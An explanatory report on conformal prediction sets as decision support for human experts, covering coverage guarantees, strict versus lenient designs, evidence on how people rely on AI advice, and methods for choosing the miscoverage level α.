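# Conformal Prediction Sets as Decision Support for Human Experts

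## What is a conformal prediction set, and how does a support system use one?

A conformal prediction set is a list of possible answers to a question, such as {cat, dog} for "which animal is in this picture?". A statistical procedure called conformal prediction builds these lists so that, over many questions, they contain the right answer at a rate the user picks beforehand, say nine times in ten. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their research group developed the procedure in the 1990s. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) reports that it has since become a mainstream way to state how uncertain a machine learning model is. In decision support, a more recent use, a computer narrows the options to a prediction set and a human expert makes the final choice. Some systems don't let the expert choose an answer outside the set.

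The tasks are multiclass classification problems, in which someone has to pick one label for each case from a fixed list of several, as a doctor does when naming the skin condition in a photograph. A classifier is a model that has learned to do this from labelled examples. For each case, it gives every possible label a score between 0 and 1. In neural networks these are usually "softmax" scores, which add up to 1. They look like probabilities but are often unreliable as probabilities. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that nothing in the softmax calculation forces the scores to match real frequencies, so a label with a score of 0.7 need not be right seven times in ten.

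A support system can show the expert either a single label or a prediction set. Bellotti and Zhao illustrate the difference with a patient who has one of four diseases, A to D. A conventional system recommends one label, such as "disease B", perhaps with a probability, and the doctor has to decide whether to believe it. A conformal predictor, the rule that turns the classifier's scores into prediction sets, might instead return {B, D}, and the doctor can then order tests that distinguish B from D. However, Hullman and colleagues note that a set alone doesn't show how credible each label is, so a doctor who sees {B, D} can't tell if the classifier scored B far higher than D.

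### Building the set

Split conformal prediction is the most widely used version of the procedure. It needs a trained classifier and a calibration set of m labeled cases not used in training. For each case x, the classifier gives each label y a score f_y(x). *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) sets out the procedure for practitioners as follows.

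1. For each calibration case, compute s(x, y) = 1 − f_y(x), where y is the true label. This conformal score is near 0 when the classifier scored the truth highly and near 1 when it was badly wrong.
2. Sort the m conformal scores from smallest to largest.
3. Choose α, the share of cases in which the set may miss the true label. Take as threshold the conformal score at rank ⌈(m+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up".
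4. For a new case, whose true label nobody knows yet, compute 1 − f_y(x) for every possible label y. The prediction set consists of all labels whose score is at most the threshold.

Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, built their decision support system on this recipe with this score.

For example, suppose there are nine calibration cases, with conformal scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.50, 0.60, 0.72 and 0.90. A new picture shows a dog, but the classifier favors cat, giving cat 0.50, dog 0.30, bear 0.15 and bird 0.05. The labels' conformal scores are therefore 0.50, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95. Since m + 1 is 10, the rank is 10(1 − α).

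| α | Rank | Threshold | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.90 | {cat, dog, bear} |
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.72 | {cat, dog} |
| 0.3 | 7 | 0.60 | {cat} |
| 0.4 | 6 | 0.50 | {cat} |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.35 | empty |

At α = 0.2 the set has shed the bear and still contains the dog. At α = 0.4 only the cat is left, and the set misses the truth. (The cat just scrapes in there, because its score equals the threshold and the rule admits ties.)

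The sets in the table are nested, so each one contains all the sets below it. This happens because raising α can only lower the threshold, and lowering the threshold can only remove labels. With this score, raising α also removes labels in a fixed order, starting with the lowest classifier score, so no choice of α can produce {dog, bear} for this picture. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) prove in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* that this limitation can reduce accuracy.

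In the example, the threshold is one of the nine calibration scores, and every α from 0.1 up to (but not including) 0.2 gives the same one. In general, m calibration cases allow only m different predictors, as Straitouri and colleagues observe, so finding the best α means comparing m candidates. When α is below 1/(m+1), here 0.1, the formula requires a tenth score but only nine exist. By convention, the threshold is then infinite and the set contains every label.

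A prediction set can also be empty, which leaves the expert nothing to choose from. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) points out that an empty set can't contain the true label, so the system may as well let the expert choose from all labels. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) instead always keeps the top-scoring label and applies the threshold only to the rest. For the dog picture at α = 0.5, the first method lets an expert who sees a dog answer "dog", while the second leaves only "cat". But only the second preserves the nesting, because with the first, the expert's options jump from one label at α = 0.4 to four at α = 0.5.

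### The guarantee on average, and the guarantee for one calibration set

Coverage is the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the true label. The best-known result about it is the marginal guarantee:

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true label) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(m+1)

The lower bound holds for any classifier, however poor, and for a calibration set of any size. It requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. The upper bound also requires that no conformal scores are tied.

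The example also shows the idea behind the proof. If the nine calibration scores and the score of the new case's true label are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from first (smallest) to tenth (largest). With α = 0.1 the threshold is the largest calibration score, so the set misses the true label only when the new score ranks tenth, which happens one time in ten. This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the classifier. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that if its scores were random noise, the sets would be random samples of the labels, just large enough to reach the target coverage. A better classifier reaches the same coverage with smaller sets.

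However, the probability in the marginal guarantee is an average over both the next case and the calibration set the designers drew. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) object that averaging over calibration sets presumes frequent recalibration on fresh data. A hospital would more likely calibrate once and then use the system on thousands of patients. It therefore needs to know the coverage given its one calibration set, which may be above or below the average.

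Fortunately the size of the luck is known. Coverage given a single calibration set follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions over the numbers between 0 and 1:

coverage given the calibration set ~ Beta(m + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(m+1)α⌋ (rounded down)

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) derive this distribution of coverage in a few lines in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. Once the threshold is fixed, coverage is the share of the population whose conformal scores are at or below it. The threshold is the k-th smallest of m randomly drawn scores, with k = m + 1 − l. Only the ranks matter, so the scores can be treated as uniform draws between 0 and 1, and the k-th smallest of m such draws has exactly this distribution. Ties in the scores can only increase coverage relative to the formula. The derivation requires independent draws, and exchangeability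 alone is not enough.

For the nine calibration cases and α = 0.1, coverage follows a Beta(9, 1) distribution. Its average is 0.9, as promised, but the chance that coverage falls below 85% is 0.85 to the ninth power, or 23%. Kladny and colleagues found similar shortfalls in real data. They trained a classifier to tell nine tissue types apart in microscope images of the colon, calibrated it on many small samples with a target of 90%, and measured the coverage each time. With ten calibration cases, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%, close to the formula's value of just under 20%. With 200 cases, none did. The spread shrinks with the square root of m, so a hundred times the data makes it ten times narrower. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases, which at a 90% target typically puts coverage between 88% and 92%.

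The marginal guarantee is also insufficient for a support system because designers want to use data to choose the α with which experts do best (later sections describe the methods). The guarantee holds only if α is independent of the calibration set. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla (2023), in *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction*, give the example of an analyst with a two-class problem who starts with 95% sets, sees that most of them contain both classes, and switches to 80%. Now α depends on the same scores that determine the threshold. For a fixed α, some calibration sets yield thresholds that are too low and others yield thresholds that are too high, and these errors average out. If the analyst picks a given α mostly when its threshold is low, the errors no longer average out.

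Straitouri and colleagues therefore give up the marginal guarantee and treat the calibration set as fixed. If m is large enough, coverage is within a small tolerance of 1 − α with high probability. This holds for one α at a time, but a designer who has looked at all m candidate values of α needs it to hold for all of them at once. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla provide this stronger guarantee. One of their constructions raises the threshold until the share of calibration scores at or below it exceeds 1 − α by a safety margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)), where δ is the accepted chance of failure. For δ = 0.1 and 1,000 calibration cases, the margin is about 0.04, which is tolerable. For nine cases it is 0.41, so a designer who wanted 80% coverage would have to include every label in every prediction set.

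Choosing α on a separate batch of labelled data avoids this problem and keeps the marginal guarantee, but leaves fewer cases for everything else. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a newer variant that lets α depend on the data without a separate batch. Its guarantee allows some excess misses, as long as they are controlled on average.

### What coverage leaves open

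Both guarantees concern long-run rates over a whole population of cases, and neither applies to the case at hand. Even Bellotti and Zhao explain the set {B, D} at a 95% level as meaning that this patient has B or D with 95% probability. Hullman and colleagues class that reading as a mistake, the same one people make with confidence intervals. The dog picture's prediction set at α = 0.5, for example, is empty, so the probability that it contains the truth is zero, not one half. The guarantee still holds because other pictures get sets that contain the truth more than half the time. No useful method can guarantee coverage of 1 − α for every individual input without assumptions about how the data are distributed.

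The coverage guarantee doesn't hold within each subgroup either. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the sets always contain the truth for A and never for B, overall coverage is exactly 90%. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) reports a milder, real case. In its audit of forecasts of the course of Alzheimer's disease, the overall rate looked fine because too much coverage for the easily predicted majority cancelled out too little for high-risk patients. The simple score 1 − f_y(x) gives the smallest sets on average but tends to give too little coverage in hard subgroups.

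The obvious remedy is to calibrate separately for each group, but each group then has a smaller calibration set, which widens the Beta distribution of its coverage. The Alzheimer's audit combined several corrections and restored the target coverage for most of its high-risk groups, but not for the rarest ones, which had fewer than 20 calibration cases.

The guarantees also lapse when the data change, even in ways a designer might think harmless. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports an experiment that kept the same kind of images and changed only how often each label occurred, and coverage fell below the target. Coverage varied by label, so changing the mix of labels changed the average coverage.

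Coverage can fall further when a system is used on another hospital's data. In *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, a study of diabetic eye disease, coverage was close to the target on images from the original source but too low on two outside datasets. In one of these, the misses were concentrated among patients with severe disease. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic cancer, reports at best about 85% coverage on a different group of patients, against a target of 95%, even with a statistical correction for the change. Recalibrating on cases from the new setting can restore the guarantee, if someone can label them.

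### Putting the set in front of an expert

How much a missed label matters depends on whether the expert can choose a label outside the prediction set. In a strict system, the expert must choose from the set. In a lenient system, the expert sees the same set, and may be encouraged to use it, but can choose any label. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez introduced the two terms to compare the designs. If the set for the dog picture is {cat}, the expert can still answer "dog" in the lenient system but must answer "cat" in the strict one.

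The level of agency is the number of answers that the system leaves open. In a strict system, α controls this number, and a smaller α gives larger sets and therefore more agency. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes the extremes for a related design, where a set with every option leaves the human full agency and a set with only the top-ranked option leaves none.

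The quantity to maximise is the success probability, the probability that the expert's final answer is correct under a given system. In a strict system it splits into two factors:

success probability = coverage × accuracy when the set contains the true label

(An empty set that the system replaces with all labels counts here as a full set.) The first factor, how often the set contains the correct label, limits the expert's accuracy. With α = 0.1, about a tenth of the sets omit the correct label, so an expert who is right 95% of the time alone would do worse with a system that forces a choice from the set. Any gain has to come from the second factor, how often the expert chooses correctly when the set contains the correct label. A larger α gives shorter sets, which should make that choice easier. A lenient system, which allows answers outside the set, doesn't limit accuracy this way, but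 its users have to judge when to leave the set. That is the main reason researchers give for forcing the choice.

The goal is complementarity, which means that the expert using the system is more accurate than either the expert or the classifier alone. De Toni and colleagues note that this is a reasonable hope only if the expert has access to information that the classifier lacks. With a strict system, the expert is working alone if every set contains all the labels, and the answer is always the classifier's if every set contains only the top-scoring label. Complementarity through a strict system therefore requires some level of agency between these extremes at which people are more accurate than at either one.

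## Why might a forced choice from a set beat a single recommended label?

A single recommended label helps only if the expert can tell, case by case, when to follow it. Suppose a system recommends "cat" for the dog picture. An expert who thinks it shows a dog has to decide whether to trust the system or their own judgment. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, calls accepting incorrect advice "over-reliance" and rejecting correct advice "under-reliance". Trusting the system less across the board doesn't solve the problem, because the expert will then reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

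A strict system doesn't require experts to judge whether to trust it, because they must choose from the set it provides. How much this helps depends on how badly people handle ordinary advice.

### How well do people use single recommendations?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). For tasks with a fixed list of options, as in classification, this gap was 0.27.

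The average combines two opposite results. Where people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and where the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy on several tasks. On bird pictures, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, less than the 73% they would have scored by always following it. The suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which would mean that the people who most need its advice are the worst at judging when to follow it.

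Later syntheses haven't overturned this result. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies. Their estimate for diagnostic accuracy rests on two of these and is too imprecise to show whether the models helped. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians with AI didn't always beat it. Most of the 140 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reported benefits for human-AI teams. However, the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently, and a benefit over unaided clinicians is what we would expect from the 2024 meta-analysis.

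Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious qualification in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found only ten in which participants in any condition were told whether their answers were right. Results tended to be better with such feedback, by 0.34 standard deviations, though the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.69. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else may explain the difference. Still, most of the evidence against single-label advice comes from people who had little chance to learn when the AI fails. The case for forcing a choice is weaker where experts soon find out the right answer than where they find out late or never.

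Without that knowledge, people separate good advice from bad rather poorly. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed over 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, including diagnoses by dermatologists and colonoscopists. When the AI disagreed with someone's first answer and was right, people switched to its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they switched about 20% of the time. So the AI's being right made a difference of only 14 percentage points. People who had not seen the AI's answer did better at recognising a correct one: as tiebreakers between the AI and another person, they sided with the AI in 71% of the cases in which it was right. (They also sided with it in about half of the cases in which it was wrong, but those were less common.)

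In other settings, people follow most AI advice, whether or not it is correct. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, participants who chose to consult a chatbot followed its correct advice over 90% of the time and its incorrect advice about 80% of the time. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the others because they include cases where the person might have agreed with the chatbot anyway. But the gap between following good and bad advice is again small, even though trust is much higher.

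Professional training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Other clinicians rely on AI too little. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* contrasts its mostly nursing participants, who accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, with 223 dermatologists in an earlier study, who relied on the AI very little.

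Efforts to help people tell good advice from bad have had modest results. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of showing explanations or the AI's confidence, and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), another meta-analysis, found that explanations add little to advice alone. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, changing when people saw the advice could reduce over-reliance but made under-reliance more likely, and overall accuracy stayed the same.

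Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 participants to judge used-car prices and showed some of them the separate conclusions behind the AI's advice, one from the photographs and one from the specifications. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two conclusions agreed. Participants who saw the conclusions agree took this as confirmation and followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing them disagree didn't change participants' decisions.

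### Moving the decision from the expert to the designer

Straitouri and colleagues propose to avoid the problem by making experts choose from a set, instead of training them out of it. They point out that people facing many options tend to draw up a shortlist before deciding, so the system takes over a step that experts would otherwise do themselves. They also cite a study of clinical text annotation, in which medical experts match phrases in doctors' notes to entries in a large catalogue. The study concluded that recommending several options may give better overall accuracy than recommending one.

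Someone still has to decide how far to trust the machine. The designer now does it, once for all cases, by choosing α. An invented example shows how much depends on this choice. An expert is right 75% of the time alone, and the classifier is right 84% of the time. With α = 0.05, the set contains the true label in 95% of cases, and in those cases the expert picks it 92% of the time. Multiplying coverage by this second factor gives 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.874, which is better than either alone. Other values of α give other products:

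| α | Coverage | Accuracy when the set contains the true label | Accuracy in the strict system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all labels) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.750 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.755 | 0.747 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.874 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.864 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.693 |

At α = 0.01 and α = 0.30, the expert is less accurate with the system than without it, and less accurate than the classifier. At α = 0.01, the sets are so long that they hardly help, and the expert loses slightly more accuracy from the few missing labels than they gain from having fewer options. At α = 0.30, the choice is nearly trivial, but the right label is missing from three sets in ten. An expert who must choose from the set can't be right when the right label is missing, so even a perfect expert can beat this classifier only if α is below 0.16.

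In the last row, each empty set counts as a wrong answer. Some sets there must be empty, because every non-empty set contains the classifier's top label, yet coverage is below the classifier's own 84% accuracy. Suppose that 25 of the 30 misses per hundred cases are empty sets, and that the system lets the expert choose from all labels in those cases, as Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez suggest. If the expert gets 15 of the 25 right, accuracy recovers to 0.843. The ceiling on accuracy then depends on the coverage of the sets the expert sees, including those expanded to all labels. Always keeping the top label would also prevent the drop in accuracy, since coverage could never fall below 84%. Neither change helps at α = 0.01, where the sets are too large.

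### What the expert has to add

The 92% in the example is more demanding than it looks. Someone who always picked the classifier's top label would be right in 84 of the 95 cases per hundred in which the set contains the truth, or 88.4%, assuming no set is empty. The whole advantage over the classifier comes from the remaining 3.6 points. If the expert managed only 85%, the strict system would be right 81% of the time, which is better than the expert's unaided 75% but worse than the classifier's 84%.

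So the expert, who is less accurate than the classifier over all labels, has to be more accurate than the classifier within the set. This is possible if the two make different mistakes. Suppose that for the dog picture, the set is {cat, dog} and the classifier ranks cat slightly above dog. The expert hesitates between dog and bear, and would guess bear without the set. The set rules out bear, and the expert can see that the animal isn't a cat, so the expert correctly chooses dog.

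Single-label advice offers no obvious route to "dog". Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, describe the usual arrangement as a selection between the human's prediction and the AI's. Here the final answer would be either the expert's "bear" or the AI's "cat". The expert might reconsider after seeing the advice and arrive at "dog", but the label "cat" doesn't suggest it.

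Suppose the expert also confuses cats with dogs and would never have said bear. The set {cat, dog} then removes an option the expert wouldn't have chosen and leaves the two they confuse. If most cases are like this, shorter sets reduce coverage and barely improve the choice, and no α will achieve complementarity. The argument therefore requires the set to exclude labels that would have misled this particular expert, not just to be shorter, but the conformal predictor excludes labels that the classifier rates as implausible.

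A good α for one group of experts may therefore be a poor one for another, so the designer needs evidence of how people choose from sets. Even good evidence can become outdated. Ferrario and colleagues point out that researchers measure complementarity afterwards, from cases with known answers, and know little about how stable it is when the AI changes or the humans learn.

### When would a right to override pay?

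The obvious objection to a strict system is that it sometimes forbids the right answer to an expert who knows it. A lenient system allows that answer, but it also allows people to leave sets that contain the truth, and anyone who does so is certain to be wrong. Suppose that people who stay inside the set choose as they would if forced. The right to override then raises accuracy only if the correct answers it rescues from outside the set outnumber those it loses when people leave a set that held the truth. (If the expert would have chosen wrongly inside the set anyway, leaving it costs nothing.)

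In 1,000 cases with α = 0.05, the set omits the true label about 50 times, and the expert in the example gets 874 answers right under compulsion. Suppose that the right to override rescues 20 of the 50. It is then harmful if it loses more than 20 of the 874, or 2.3%. Even an expert who rescued all 50 could afford to lose at most 5.7%. In general, overriding pays if

r / l > (1 − α) / α

where r is the share of rescued answers among cases whose set omits the truth, and l is the share of lost answers among cases whose set contains it. At α = 0.05, r has to be more than 19 times l. At α = 0.2, it only has to be more than four times l. The right to override is thus worth least when coverage is high, and gains value if coverage drops, say because the hospital uses the system on a different kind of patient. If coverage is really 85% instead of 95%, the required ratio falls from 19 to under six.

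Single-label advice has to pass the same test, because it amounts to a lenient system in which every set contains one label. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a version of this test for tasks with two possible answers. They assume that the AI is more accurate than the human and that when the two agree, their shared answer is final. Under these assumptions, the human and AI together beat either alone if and only if the human overrides more wrong AI answers than correct ones, because the final answer differs from the AI's only when the human overrides it.

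They then counted both kinds of override in seven sets of clinical data. Clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw advice from a real or simulated AI, and gave a final answer. Complementarity appeared in three of the seven. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and overrides did more harm than good. On knee scans, for example, clinicians kept a correct diagnosis against wrong advice 202 times and kept a wrong diagnosis against correct advice 238 times. On videos of colorectal lesions, where clinicians were more accurate than the AI, the counts were 954 and 251.

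Campagner and colleagues call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less likely to correct its errors. But their counts can't show that people became less vigilant, because a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more chances to reject correct advice. This would produce some of the pattern even if the clinicians' vigilance never changed.

It is hard to say how far these results apply to sets. Coverage is usually higher than the classifier's accuracy, so overriding a set can correct fewer errors than overriding a single label. But people also have less reason to override a set, because someone who distrusts the top label can often find their own answer elsewhere in it. We can't tell from the arithmetic which effect is larger, although participants in Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's large experiment did better when they couldn't override the set.

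Straitouri and colleagues argue that letting experts choose labels outside the set also reduces the designer's control, because α no longer determines how often a missing label leads to an error. They accept that an expert should be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances, and they compare their system to aircraft systems that restrict what pilots can do in normal flight.

### Handing over whole cases instead

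With a deferral system, the expert also doesn't have to decide whether to trust the machine. A rule assigns each decision entirely to either the classifier or the human, an approach also called algorithmic triage. A strict system would do the same if its sets contained either one label or all of them. Straitouri and colleagues note that the best conformal predictor may work this way for some classifiers and data.

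With two possible labels, a system that gives the expert a prediction set can hardly be anything but a deferral system, since a non-empty set contains either one label or both. With three or more labels, a set can do better. Suppose the classifier would label a picture of a dog "cat" and the expert would label it "bear". A deferral system gets it wrong whichever of them decides. The set {cat, dog} rules out "bear", and the expert can then rule out "cat". A set like this doesn't fit Campagner and colleagues' description of conformal prediction as a family of techniques for building deferral systems, in which only one agent produces the final judgment.

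Deferral has a higher theoretical limit than the example might suggest. If the expert and the classifier from the table made their errors independently, both would be wrong in 0.25 × 0.16 = 4% of cases. A rule that always picked whoever was right would score 96%, far above the strict system's 87.4%. But such a rule has to predict who will be right before anyone knows the answer. This is the same problem as judging when to trust the AI, except that a machine now has to solve it. A conformal predictor avoids this problem because it only has to include the correct label in the set often enough.

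One limit of conformal sets is that their length depends only on the classifier's scores. When those scores are spread over many labels, the expert gets a long list, even on a case where the expert does no better than the classifier. A designer can build a deferral rule from the expert's record that keeps cases away from an expert who tends to get them wrong. Deferral also saves more of the expert's time, because the expert never sees the cases that go to the machine. A system that forces a choice from the set saves that time only when the set contains a single label.

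## How can the set be fitted to a model of the expert?

To choose α well, a designer has to know how accurate the expert would be with the sets each candidate value produces. With 1,200 calibration cases there are 1,200 candidates, and testing each one on people would require a great many answers. Straitouri and colleagues instead predict the accuracy from the answers the expert gives without help. They use a standard model of choice to predict how the same expert would answer if only some of the labels were available.

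### From unaided answers to choices within a set

The expert's unaided answers go into a confusion matrix, a table that shows, for each true label, how often the expert gives each possible answer. Suppose an expert looks at many pictures of dogs and calls 60% of them dogs, 25% bears, 10% cats and 5% birds. These four numbers form the "dog" row of the matrix. The model assumes that when the system removes some options, the expert's answers fall on the remaining ones in the same proportions as before. If C(y, y′) is the share of cases with true label y that the unaided expert labels y′, the probability of a correct answer from a set S that contains y is

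P(correct) = C(y, y) / (the sum of C(y, y′) over all labels y′ in S)

This is a multinomial logit model, which economists use to predict how people choose among products. Its usual form takes the exponential of the chooser's preference for each option. Straitouri and colleagues set each preference to the logarithm of the matching entry in the confusion matrix, so the exponentials and logarithms cancel.

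For the dog picture from the first section, the conformal predictor returned {cat, dog, bear} at α = 0.1, {cat, dog} at α = 0.2 and {cat} at α = 0.3. The expert is right 60% of the time when choosing from all four labels. The model predicts that this changes to 0.60/0.95 = 63% with {cat, dog, bear}, 0.60/0.70 = 86% with {cat, dog}, and zero with {cat}. Most of the gain comes from removing the bear, because this expert mistakes dogs for bears more often than for anything else. A different expert, who called 30% of dogs cats and only 5% bears, would be right only 67% of the time with {cat, dog}.

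### Searching for the best α

The search needs the confusion matrix, the calibration set and a second batch of labelled cases, the estimation set. It then runs as follows.

1. List the m values of α that give different thresholds.
2. For each α, build the prediction set for every case in the estimation set.
3. Use the formula to compute the expert's chance of being right in each case, counting zero if the set omits the true label.
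4. Average these chances to get an estimate of the success probability at that α.
5. Subtract a safety margin from each estimate and pick the α with the highest result.

With m estimation cases, the margin is √(ln(m/δ)/(2m)), where δ is the accepted chance of failure. The margin is the same for every α, so subtracting it doesn't change their ranking, and the search picks the α with the highest estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expert's accuracy at the chosen α is within two margins of the accuracy at the best α.

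This guarantee is loose. For δ = 0.1 and 1,200 cases, two margins are 12.5 percentage points, which is more than many of the potential gains. In the simulations, though, the chosen α performed almost as well as the best one. The guarantee also accounts only for sampling error in the estimation cases and assumes that the formula describes the expert correctly.

The proof doesn't use the coverage guarantee, so the same search would work for any finite list of rules for building sets, conformal or not.

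### What if removing an option changes the odds?

In the example, the odds of "dog" against "cat" are six to one whether or not "bear" is on the list. Economists call this assumption the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that many experiments have found settings where it fails. Experts who would have said "bear" may not switch to "dog" and "cat" in a ratio of six to one, because whatever made the dog look like a bear may also make it look more like one of those animals than the other.

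To test how much this matters, they ran the search as before but changed how the simulated expert behaved afterwards. A number p between 0 and 1 determined what fraction of the removed options' probability went to the wrong labels left in the set. With the set {cat, dog}, removing "bear" and "bird" frees 30 percentage points. At p = 0.5, half of that goes to "cat", which rises from 10 to 25, and the expert is right in 60/85 = 71% of cases instead of 86%. At p = 1, "cat" rises to 40 and the expert is right 60% of the time, the same as without the system.

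Straitouri and colleagues report that the system is robust to strong violations of this kind. On a set of real photographs, the simulated expert still benefited at p = 1. However, the researchers attribute this to the many prediction sets that contained only the true label. At p = 1, a set with more than one label never improves the expert's choice, so all of the benefit comes from cases in which the classifier has in effect answered alone, as in the deferral systems described earlier. The test also goes no further than p = 1, where a shorter list doesn't help, so it doesn't cover experts who would become worse at recognising the right answer if given a shorter list.

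### Simulated gains

Straitouri and colleagues first generated artificial tasks with ten labels, and combined classifiers of four levels of accuracy with simulated experts of four levels. The cells show the simulated expert's accuracy with the system:

| Classifier alone | Expert 0.3 | Expert 0.5 | Expert 0.7 | Expert 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
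| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

An expert with an accuracy of 0.5, working with a classifier with an accuracy of 0.7, reached 0.80, ten points above the classifier alone. The gain over the more accurate of the two is largest when they are about equally accurate (18 points when both are at 0.5) and almost disappears when one is much more accurate than the other. More accurate experts also did best with a smaller α, which gives larger sets.

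The system was more useful when there were more possible labels. With 100 labels instead of ten, the expert with an accuracy of 0.5 and the classifier with an accuracy of 0.7 together reached 0.91. The search also needed little data. Averaged over experts, the relative gain in accuracy was 47.6% with 160 calibration and 160 estimation cases, and 48.7% with 1,200 of each.

These gains depend on how the simulated experts make mistakes. Their errors were spread almost evenly over the nine wrong labels and, for a given true label, didn't depend on the case. Cases that were hard for the classifier were therefore no harder for the expert than others with the same true label. As argued in the previous section, a set helps most when the expert and the classifier make different mistakes, and these simulations meet that condition almost perfectly.

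The second experiment used real people's mistakes. CIFAR-10H contains 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, and about 50 people labeled each photograph. Straitouri and colleagues pooled these labels into one confusion matrix, so their "expert" is an average person who is right 94.7% of the time. They compared their system with one that always shows the classifier's k highest-scoring labels, using the best value of k.

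| Classifier | Classifier alone | Best fixed-length list | Conformal sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 0.928 | 0.967 | 0.987 |
| PreResNet-110 | 0.944 | 0.972 | 0.989 |
| DenseNet | 0.964 | 0.980 | 0.990 |

With the weakest classifier, the system would have an error rate of 1.3%, compared with 7.2% for the classifier alone and 5.3% for the person alone. A fixed-length list does worse because it must be the same length for clear and unclear pictures. The conformal sets contained barely more than one label on average, so the simulated person had no choice to make for most pictures and chose only when the classifier was in doubt.

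Nobody used the system in this study. The CIFAR-10H annotators labelled the photographs from the full list of classes, without seeing prediction sets. The figures for the system come from the logit formula, which the search also used to choose α.

Another weakness of that formula, besides the question of odds, is that it applies the same "dog" row to every dog picture. A conformal predictor puts "cat" in the set mainly when the dog looks like a cat, and people probably also say "cat" more often for those pictures than for dogs in general. If so, the formula overestimates accuracy when the set gives the expert more than one label to choose from.

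An additional experiment in the same paper suggests that this matters. Straitouri and colleagues divided the photographs into easy, medium and hard by how many people had labelled them correctly, and gave each level its own confusion matrix. With ResNet-110, the system's simulated error rate rose by almost half, from 1.3% to 1.9%, though it still beat both the person and the classifier. Three levels are also a coarse division, and a photograph's difficulty doesn't indicate which wrong label it resembles.

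### When the best set isn't a conformal set

The search finds a good α, but it can only choose among conformal sets, which drop the classifier's lowest-rated labels first. De Toni and colleagues give an example with three labels in which this restriction lowers accuracy.

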